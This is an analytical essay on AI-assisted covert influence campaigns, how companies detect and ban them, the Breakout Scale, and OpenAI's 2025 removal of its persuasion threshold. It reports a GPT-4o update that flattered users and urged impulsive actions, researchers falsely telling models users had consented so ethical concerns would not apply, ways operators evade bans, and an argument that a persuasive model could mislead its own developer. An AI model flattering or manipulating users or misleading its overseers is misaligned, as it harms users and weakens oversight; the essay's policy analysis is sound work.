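Investigators often start with signs of who is behind an account. In August 2026, OpenAI banned a group of users who wrote prompts in Russian and hid their location with virtual private networks, because OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), they also told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. The users described in OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) wrote in Simplified Chinese, used terms typical of China's public security system, and called their social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood platforms with comments.

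Investigators can compare what an account generates with what appears online. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) reproduces six posts, each from a different X account, that match a batch of comments from one ChatGPT account. Once investigators have found the fake accounts, they can look for others that repost the same material or react to the same posts within hours of each other.

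Other companies supply some of the leads. OpenAI's *Operation "Uncle Spam"* (2025) describes a Chinese network that wrote posts for both sides of divisive American debates, which OpenAI found through a tip from Meta. Such tips help because OpenAI can see the text its models write but not everywhere it ends up. Meta can see who is posting, though it usually can't tell which AI model wrote the text.

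Harmless-looking requests can reveal more about covert operations than harmful ones. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. Those reports gave OpenAI evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent.

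### Campaigns exposed in 2026

The most successful campaign OpenAI has reported is Dark Clark, a Russian operation it exposed on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The operators ran a fake Latin American think tank under an invented director, Mia Clark. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that they recruited local staff, who interviewed experts and wrote reports without knowing they were working for Russians. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

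The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In one report, they claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one of the events took place. After a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed Bandera supporters from entering the country.

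OpenAI could not confirm everything in the reports. The operators sometimes took credit for other people's work and asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could claim. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned.

On the same day, OpenAI exposed an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. The articles were mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that almost 100 of them appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, although many attracted few comments or reactions. OpenAI thought a commercial firm might have been running the campaign for a client, but could not identify it.

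The Russian users banned in August were promoting the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts that linked to the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that the site also listed at least three of the think tank's current or former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Most posts got few views, but the operators' Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

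Anthropic's cases for the same period include more direct use of a model to spread propaganda. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the company removed three accounts run by people working in or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. The operators used Claude to write content, make it look like independent news, and spread it on X, Instagram and TikTok. According to the radio station WDBO, Anthropic described nine influence campaigns in all. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people and used them to push the same political view for a week.

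Google has reported on Gemini by type of user instead of by campaign. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, published in January 2025, attributed about three-quarters of influence operations' use of Gemini to Iranian groups. The groups used it for research, translation and inventing personas, among other things. This helps show who wants to use AI for propaganda, but not how many people saw the results.

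### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates the impact of campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far a campaign's message spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution in 2020.

| Category | How far the message spreads | OpenAI's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign that it reached a wider audience | "Tech and Tariffs" |
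| 2 | Several platforms, or a wider audience on one platform, but not both | |
| 3 | Several platforms and a wider audience | Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social networks | The invented journalists |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A change of policy, another concrete response, or a call for violence | None reported |

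The scale is practical because investigators can often find public evidence that a message spread, whereas they would need a survey to measure whether it changed anyone's mind. But a high rating does not mean a campaign persuaded many people. For example, a government's denial of a false rumour counts as evidence of impact, even though it may stop people from believing the rumour.

The scale is even less useful for private manipulation. A scammer who used a chatbot to take the savings of a thousand pensioners might leave no public trace, so the scam would score very low. OpenAI uses the scale for influence operations and would need another measure, such as victims' losses, for fraud.

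The highest ratings did not depend on unusually persuasive writing by a model. According to KJZZ, OpenAI found that campaigns placing stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those relying on fake social media accounts. The operators reached the existing audience of a newspaper or a school, and AI mainly saved them work.

### What low ratings can prove

Most campaigns in OpenAI's reports have had little impact. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) notes that none of the first five campaigns OpenAI reported, in May 2024, rated higher than 2 for impact. By October 2025 the company had reported disrupting more than 40 networks of all kinds, including scams and surveillance (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). These reports don't necessarily show that enforcement works.

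Enforcement may be part of why these campaigns failed, since a campaign that loses its accounts early has less time to build an audience. But many would probably have failed anyway, because mass persuasion is difficult and most propaganda gets little attention. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare campaigns it stopped early with similar ones it stopped late or missed.

The timing of the Iranian campaign is also evidence that OpenAI does not always catch operations early. The operators placed articles under invented names for more than a year, from July 2025 to October 2026, although OpenAI may have identified the accounts well before it published its report.

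The low ratings may also reflect which campaigns are easiest to catch. Suppose 100 campaigns use a company's models, of which 80 are clumsy and have little impact, and 20 are skilful and dangerous. The company catches 48 of the clumsy ones and two of the skilful ones. Its reports would then show that 96 per cent of the campaigns it caught had little impact, even though 18 of the 20 dangerous ones carried on. Dark Clark suggests the problem is real. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the operators' use of AI as a shortcut helped to get them caught. OpenAI might never have found its highest-rated case if the operators had written their own memos.

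Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" the company has found, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common influence operations are or how much impact the average one has.

A company's own interests can also affect which campaigns it exposes. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two Chinese campaigns that had no meaningful impact beyond their own accounts. One criticised American data centres, and the other was linked to accounts that falsely claimed hackers had stolen ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI had good reason to expose both because they were covert and foreign. But it also needs data centres, and it presented the report as part of a defence of "democratic AI". Readers cannot tell whether it would have given the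 same attention to an equally small campaign in favour of data centres.

Independent investigators could help to estimate how much the companies miss. If two groups search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough total:

total campaigns ≈ found by the first group × found by the second group ÷ found by both

If OpenAI found 30 campaigns that used its models, social networks found 40, and 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 100, and OpenAI would have caught about 30 per cent. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It works less well if the groups give each other tips, because the overlap grows and the estimated total becomes too low. OpenAI and the social networks would have to record who found each campaign first.

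Both platforms and academic groups have found influence operations that use AI. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts. About 79,400 Instagram accounts followed at least one of the fake accounts in the Iran-linked network. *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (Schneier, 2025) discusses a campaign identified by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Citizen Lab thought the Israeli government or a closely supervised contractor was probably behind it.

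### Models the company does not control

A ban covers only one company's services. In January 2024 OpenAI cut off Delphi, a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. The political group behind the chatbot reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*.

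Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can still write a usage policy, but cannot read those users' prompts or close their accounts. If the Burke Institute's promoters had used such a model, most of the signals that led OpenAI to them would not have existed. Social networks could still find the fake accounts that post the text, as X did when it suspended accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" independently of OpenAI.

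Switching between commercial models causes a similar problem. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian campaign that the company first exposed in October 2024 and that was using its models again a year later. The operators also used other companies' AI tools to make videos. OpenAI caught them again, but its earlier ban had interrupted the campaign without ending it.

### Use that nobody notices

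An experiment on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that OpenAI used for its persuasion tests, shows how easily a small operation can go unnoticed. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there without disclosing that AI had written them. The models wrote as invented people, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers had a model guess the other person's age, gender and politics from their past posts, then tailored the argument to that profile.

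The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They falsely wrote in the instructions that the forum's users had given informed consent, so that ethical concerns would not affect the models' output. They claimed in a draft paper, which they later decided not to publish, that the models' comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human comments did.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. Reddit said it had detected many of the fake accounts, but there is no public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic noticed. The experiment is evidence that a careful group can use the companies' models to deceive hundreds of people without losing access. It is a poor test of how well the companies catch mass propaganda, because it averaged only about 15 comments a day, far fewer than a large campaign would produce.

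Tests of individual responses suggest that refusals do not reliably enforce the ban on campaigning either. In August 2023 the Washington Post got ChatGPT to write messages urging particular groups of voters to support a candidate, which OpenAI's rules already prohibited. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published rules, mainly by having each model judge its own responses. By its own judgement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored an average of 79 per cent for following the company's rules, but it scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. In the large persuasion trials, models told to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump also generally did so.

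None of these tests measures how often OpenAI closes the accounts of people who run real campaigns. To find out, researchers could set up mock campaigns, send all the messages to volunteers, and record how long each account stayed open. But OpenAI's usage policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers who did this without permission would risk a ban for the test itself. OpenAI could solve this by authorising the tests and agreeing in advance to let the researchers publish the results.

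### Persuasion that breaks no rule

Even perfect enforcement would not stop a lot of persuasion. A political party can ask ChatGPT for the best possible doorstep script and give it to 5,000 volunteers, because OpenAI allows scripts that people deliver themselves. If the script is unusually persuasive, the party gains much of the benefit of an AI campaign without automating any messages.

The definition of political campaigning also leaves out issues that are not on a ballot. A company could use ChatGPT to write signed, accurate posts in favour of a new data centre. These posts might count as lobbying, which OpenAI bans but does not define on its help page. If not, OpenAI could act only by showing that the posts were manipulative, but choosing favourable facts is normal in public debate.

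This gap is largely deliberate. An AI company that stopped people from making honest arguments because the arguments worked too well would have enormous power over politics. But if the danger comes from the quality of persuasion, as OpenAI feared in 2023, its rules offer little protection, because people can use a very persuasive model openly.

### When the model influences its users

Usage policies do not help when the model causes the problem, because there is no user to ban. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, ten days after removing persuasion from its thresholds. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April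 after many users complained.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a training change that rewarded the model for responses users had marked with a thumbs-up. People tend to like flattery, so the model learned to flatter them. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

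Public complaints worked quickly because the flattery was obvious. A model that gently pushed users towards one political party might go unnoticed for much longer, especially if they enjoyed talking to it.

Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold would not have covered this case either, since it applies only to misuse. OpenAI responded by promising to test models for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even if users liked the model in trials. This requires the company to check models before release but does not set a capability threshold.

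### Whether a threshold would catch more

Supporters of OpenAI's decision can reply that a capability threshold would close few of these gaps. The safeguards a threshold requires would also rely on refusals, monitoring and bans. The Zurich researchers' false claim about consent might have worked just as well on a model that had crossed a persuasion threshold. A safety researcher who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, partly because the risk is hard to evaluate before release.

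Anthropic reports that the influence operations it disrupted used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its more advanced Fable and Mythos models. The operators of Dark Clark mainly wanted help with office work. Investigators found both groups, though a threshold for exceptional persuasive ability would not have stopped either.

Enforcement can also adapt faster than capability thresholds. After exposing one fake think tank, OpenAI's investigators can look for others the next day. Google DeepMind took seven months to publish the next version of its framework, and left the wording on manipulation unchanged. But a company can loosen enforcement just as quickly. In November 2022, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead, a change it recorded in two sentences of its changelog.

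A threshold would help most with open-weight models, because a developer has no control over a model after publishing the weights. If tests before release showed that the model was dangerously persuasive, the developer could keep the weights private. This would work only if developers of open models adopted such thresholds, and a propagandist could still use any model already public.

Under the usage policy, OpenAI can ban the people it catches without estimating how many it misses. If a model crossed a persuasion threshold, OpenAI would also have to defend its monitoring before release, and the Zurich experiment would be evidence against that monitoring.

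## Whether dropping persuasion was a retreat

When OpenAI removed its persuasion threshold in April 2025, it no longer had to show before release that its defences against persuasion were good enough. Critics called this a step back on safety, arguing that OpenAI had dropped a commitment, that the public had lost information, and that the company had acted for commercial reasons.

### The reaction in April 2025

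Goldman and Kahn collected many of the early reactions for Fortune the day after the change. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, called the new framework "another example of the technology sector's hubris". She thought OpenAI had ignored the contexts in which persuasion can be extremely dangerous, such as among children or people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools to fight AI-manipulated content, considered the change a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, welcomed OpenAI's openness about its thinking but said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk less priority just as their models were getting closer to posing it.

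Some of that week's harshest comments were about other parts of the framework. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, warned of a race to the bottom because OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose). Zvi Mowshowitz called the rules on releasing high-risk models a "rather large retreat" but then acknowledged that they worked much as before.

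Mowshowitz objected strongly to dropping persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he describes the old persuasion category as one of the best features of the 2023 framework. He agrees that society has to deal with many of the effects of AI persuasion, but doubts that it could cope with a model that can talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI's criteria can exclude harms that people are able to stop after they begin. He finds this reasonable in general but questions whether it works for persuasion, because the people who would have to stop the harm may be the ones the model has persuaded. They could include the model's developer, whom a sufficiently persuasive model could convince that it was not very persuasive.

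This is a good argument for watching for extreme persuasive ability, but it has less support at current levels. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, most of the effect of a single conversation had disappeared five to ten months later. Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well below the old critical level, but those experiments did not test whether persuaded people would resist correction.

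Other observers were less worried. Shyam Krishna, who leads research on AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics, where the persuasive power of AI was "still a contested issue". The anonymous researcher who found the change reasonable called persuasion a more amorphous and ambivalent risk than weapons or cyberattacks. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

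Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, also agreed with the decision, writing in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that removing persuasion "seems right to me". He agreed even though he calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on AI safety in the same post. But he was thinking mainly of models that change people's views, and he remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. OpenAI's old category covered all of these, so he agreed with only part of what the company did.

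The persuasion decision received less attention later. In September 2025, Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* mentioned it as a contrast to Google DeepMind's new threshold but did not take a side. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* focused on hacking, monitoring and paused training.

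### The commitment OpenAI dropped

In 2023, OpenAI promised to treat the risk from persuasion the same way as the risk from biological weapons. It would test each model before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind it more than doubled. It would also test versions fine-tuned for misuse, to find the worst the model could do.

| | Persuasion under the 2023 framework | Persuasion under the April 2025 framework |
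|---|---|---|
| Testing | Required throughout development | OpenAI says it continues to study persuasion, but sets no schedule |
| Rating | One of four levels | None |
| If the remaining risk is too high | OpenAI must hold back the release or stop development | No rule |
| Internal reporting | Monthly reports to the Safety Advisory Group, company leaders and the board | No rule |
| Outside checks | Audits by qualified third parties | No rule |
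| After release | Monitoring for misuse | Monitoring and investigations of misuse |

OpenAI dropped a commitment that its usage policy and Model Spec do not replace, because neither sets a level of persuasive ability at which the company must hold back a model. OpenAI can now release a much more persuasive model without having to decide whether it is too persuasive.

The old commitment was weaker than some reports suggested. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had promised not to release any model above medium risk. That limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, so the company could have released a highly persuasive model if it had shown that its safeguards reduced the risk to medium or lower.

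The persuasion rule had apparently never stopped a release. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to release in all the areas it tracked. Stein-Perlman also says that OpenAI ignored its promises to arrange outside audits and to test fine-tuned models. If he is right, OpenAI never put part of its commitment into practice. He calls the new wording on outside review weaker but more honest. However, outsiders can no longer hold OpenAI to the stronger promise.

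The rule would probably have mattered more as models improved. By 2026, AI models could out-persuade champion debaters in text conversations, which goes well beyond the "typical human-written content" of OpenAI's old medium level. OpenAI would probably have had to decide whether one of its models had reached the high level. It could still have said no, because it had never defined a "country-wide change agent". But the debating results make Bogen's concern about timing more convincing than it was in April 2025.

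European law has since restored part of the obligation. When OpenAI removed persuasion, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that the latest draft of the EU's Code of Practice made testing models for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The final Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI signed it. But OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the public version still sets no level of manipulative ability at which OpenAI would hold back a release.

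### What the public can still see

The 2023 framework required OpenAI to share its persuasion results internally and with the board, but not to publish them. OpenAI published its findings anyway. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists six releases for which it had done so: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5.

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's list of Tracked Categories in April 2025, it also made a firmer promise to publish its results for each remaining category by writing it into the framework.

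OpenAI's later ratings follow the new list. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats the models Sol, Terra and Luna as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and places them below High in AI self-improvement. It does not rate them for persuasion. The framework no longer requires a test of how well a model persuades people, and it is unconfirmed whether any OpenAI system card since April 2025 includes one.

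Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for persuasion before release. OpenAI said only that it would handle the risk outside the framework and continue to study persuasion, so it may still run such tests internally. Internal tests would help OpenAI notice a dangerous model, but outsiders could not check the results unless the company published them.

OpenAI has published new tests for a related problem, emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, released in October 2025, compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an update launched on 3 October, using other language models to check whether the responses broke OpenAI's policies. OpenAI had also worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. OpenAI says this work led to 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

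These tests are relevant to Radsch's concern about vulnerable users. A lonely teenager may be in more danger from a chatbot that encourages dependence than from one that writes excellent campaign leaflets. But OpenAI checked what the model wrote, not how it affected the reader. The results also provide little evidence about whether someone could use the model to win votes.

The persuasion scores had been more useful than the ratings. A medium rating showed only that a model fell within a wide range, whereas readers could compare models by their scores on the same test. In the codeword test, for example, o3-mini succeeded far more often than deep research. If a later model had suddenly done much better, readers could have asked OpenAI why. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed the low and medium levels, because the old scale helped him think about how dangerous each model was. OpenAI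 said those levels had played no operational role.

Academic researchers have filled some of the gap. In November 2025, about three months after GPT-5's release, they measured how far it could move political opinions. Outside researchers have less reason than OpenAI to play down a worrying result, but OpenAI can test a model before its public release, using a version that almost never refuses. The public has lost a regular source of early evidence, though it can still learn a lot about released models from outside research.

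### Evidence of a commercial motive

Etzioni said one "has to wonder" whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Marcus told Fortune that competitive pressure governs OpenAI's decisions. Neither offered evidence about the persuasion decision in particular, and no internal document or named insider appears to have linked it to revenue.

Some circumstantial evidence suggests that dropping persuasion was a retreat. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed the framework right before it released o3, one of its most advanced models at the time. The timing would be more suspicious if o3 had been close to a high persuasion rating, but there is no public sign that it was. OpenAI later made versions of deep research available in the API, but this adds little evidence because nobody has confirmed that persuasion was why it had held them back.

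OpenAI explained the update by saying that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up. Good persuasion tests are hard to fit into that schedule because they need human volunteers and sometimes weeks of follow-up. But OpenAI did not connect its release pace to persuasion, and it kept slower "deep dives" for the risks it still tracked.

Other evidence suggests that the motive was not simply commercial. OpenAI bans political campaigns from using its models to produce messages at scale, which turns away customers who would probably pay for the service. It also kept its cybersecurity threshold, which later delayed some of its research. According to Free Press Journal, a significant amount of Astra-related and cyber-related research was still on hold in August 2026 until it could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny by then, so its conduct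 in 2026 is only weak evidence of its motives in 2025.

OpenAI says it wanted to focus on the most serious risks. The new framework goes further than the old one by giving AI self-improvement its own category, requiring a report on safeguards for highly capable models, and covering some dangers from misaligned models used inside the company. Stein-Perlman thought its structure was more sensible overall but found many of the details inadequate.

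Wanting to focus is a better reason for OpenAI to stop holding back releases over persuasion than to stop publishing the test results. Two of the three persuasion tests it ran on deep research used another AI model as the target, so the company did not need to recruit volunteers. It could have kept publishing those scores with little effort. They were imperfect measures of real persuasion, but readers could have used them to compare each new model with the last.

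OpenAI may have a document that would help to settle its motive. Under the 2023 framework, any team that wanted to change the framework had to submit its proposal to the Safety Advisory Group with a summary of the evidence for and against. If OpenAI followed this procedure, the summary should give its reasons for dropping persuasion. It might also show whether staff expected a model to reach the high level soon. Without such evidence, the commercial motive is conjecture. The critics don't need to prove that motive to make their main case, since a company can remove a useful safeguard for sincere reasons.

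### Anthropic's deleted footnote

Anthropic had no persuasion threshold to drop, so the charge that it broke a commitment hardly applies. The footnote it deleted in February 2026 did not require it to run a test, publish a result or delay a model. The deletion did remove a public acknowledgement that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous and a suggestion that Anthropic's policy might one day cover it. There is no evidence of a commercial motive for deleting this footnote in particular.

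The two companies are nevertheless in much the same position, because neither one's voluntary framework would require it to hold back a model whose persuasive ability could be misused. Anyone who thinks such a model would be dangerous has reason to criticise both. OpenAI deserves more criticism if the concern is whether companies keep their promises. Marcus' complaint that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone" was about another change, but it also applies to the decision to drop persuasion.

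If critics object only when a company drops a threshold, they give other companies a reason never to adopt one. A cautious executive who saw the reaction to OpenAI might prefer to write a vague footnote or nothing at all. But if companies could drop thresholds without criticism, a promise to respect one would be worth very little. A fair compromise would be to expect a company to publish the evidence that changed its mind, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did.

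### Google DeepMind's opposite move

Google DeepMind added its harmful manipulation threshold five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, including studies with human participants. Two months later, it published results for Gemini 3 Pro. Since one of OpenAI's main competitors could test a flagship model on people and publish the results, competition alone did not force OpenAI to give up its commitment to test.

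But the comparison does not show that OpenAI was wrong about how severe the risk is, because Google DeepMind applied less strict criteria when it included manipulation. Google DeepMind's threshold also leaves out much of the written propaganda that OpenAI's old category covered.

It is also hard to tell how much Google's new threshold reflects greater caution. The company had signed the EU's Code by early August 2025 and had to assess manipulation anyway, so legal compliance may partly explain the timing. The threshold has probably required little of Google beyond the testing, since Gemini 3 Pro came nowhere near the level that would trigger a warning.

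Google DeepMind's commitment will be harder to keep if a future model reaches that warning level. The company could add safeguards, even if that delayed the product, or it could move the warning level, as its framework allows. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework no longer requires OpenAI to make that choice for persuasion.
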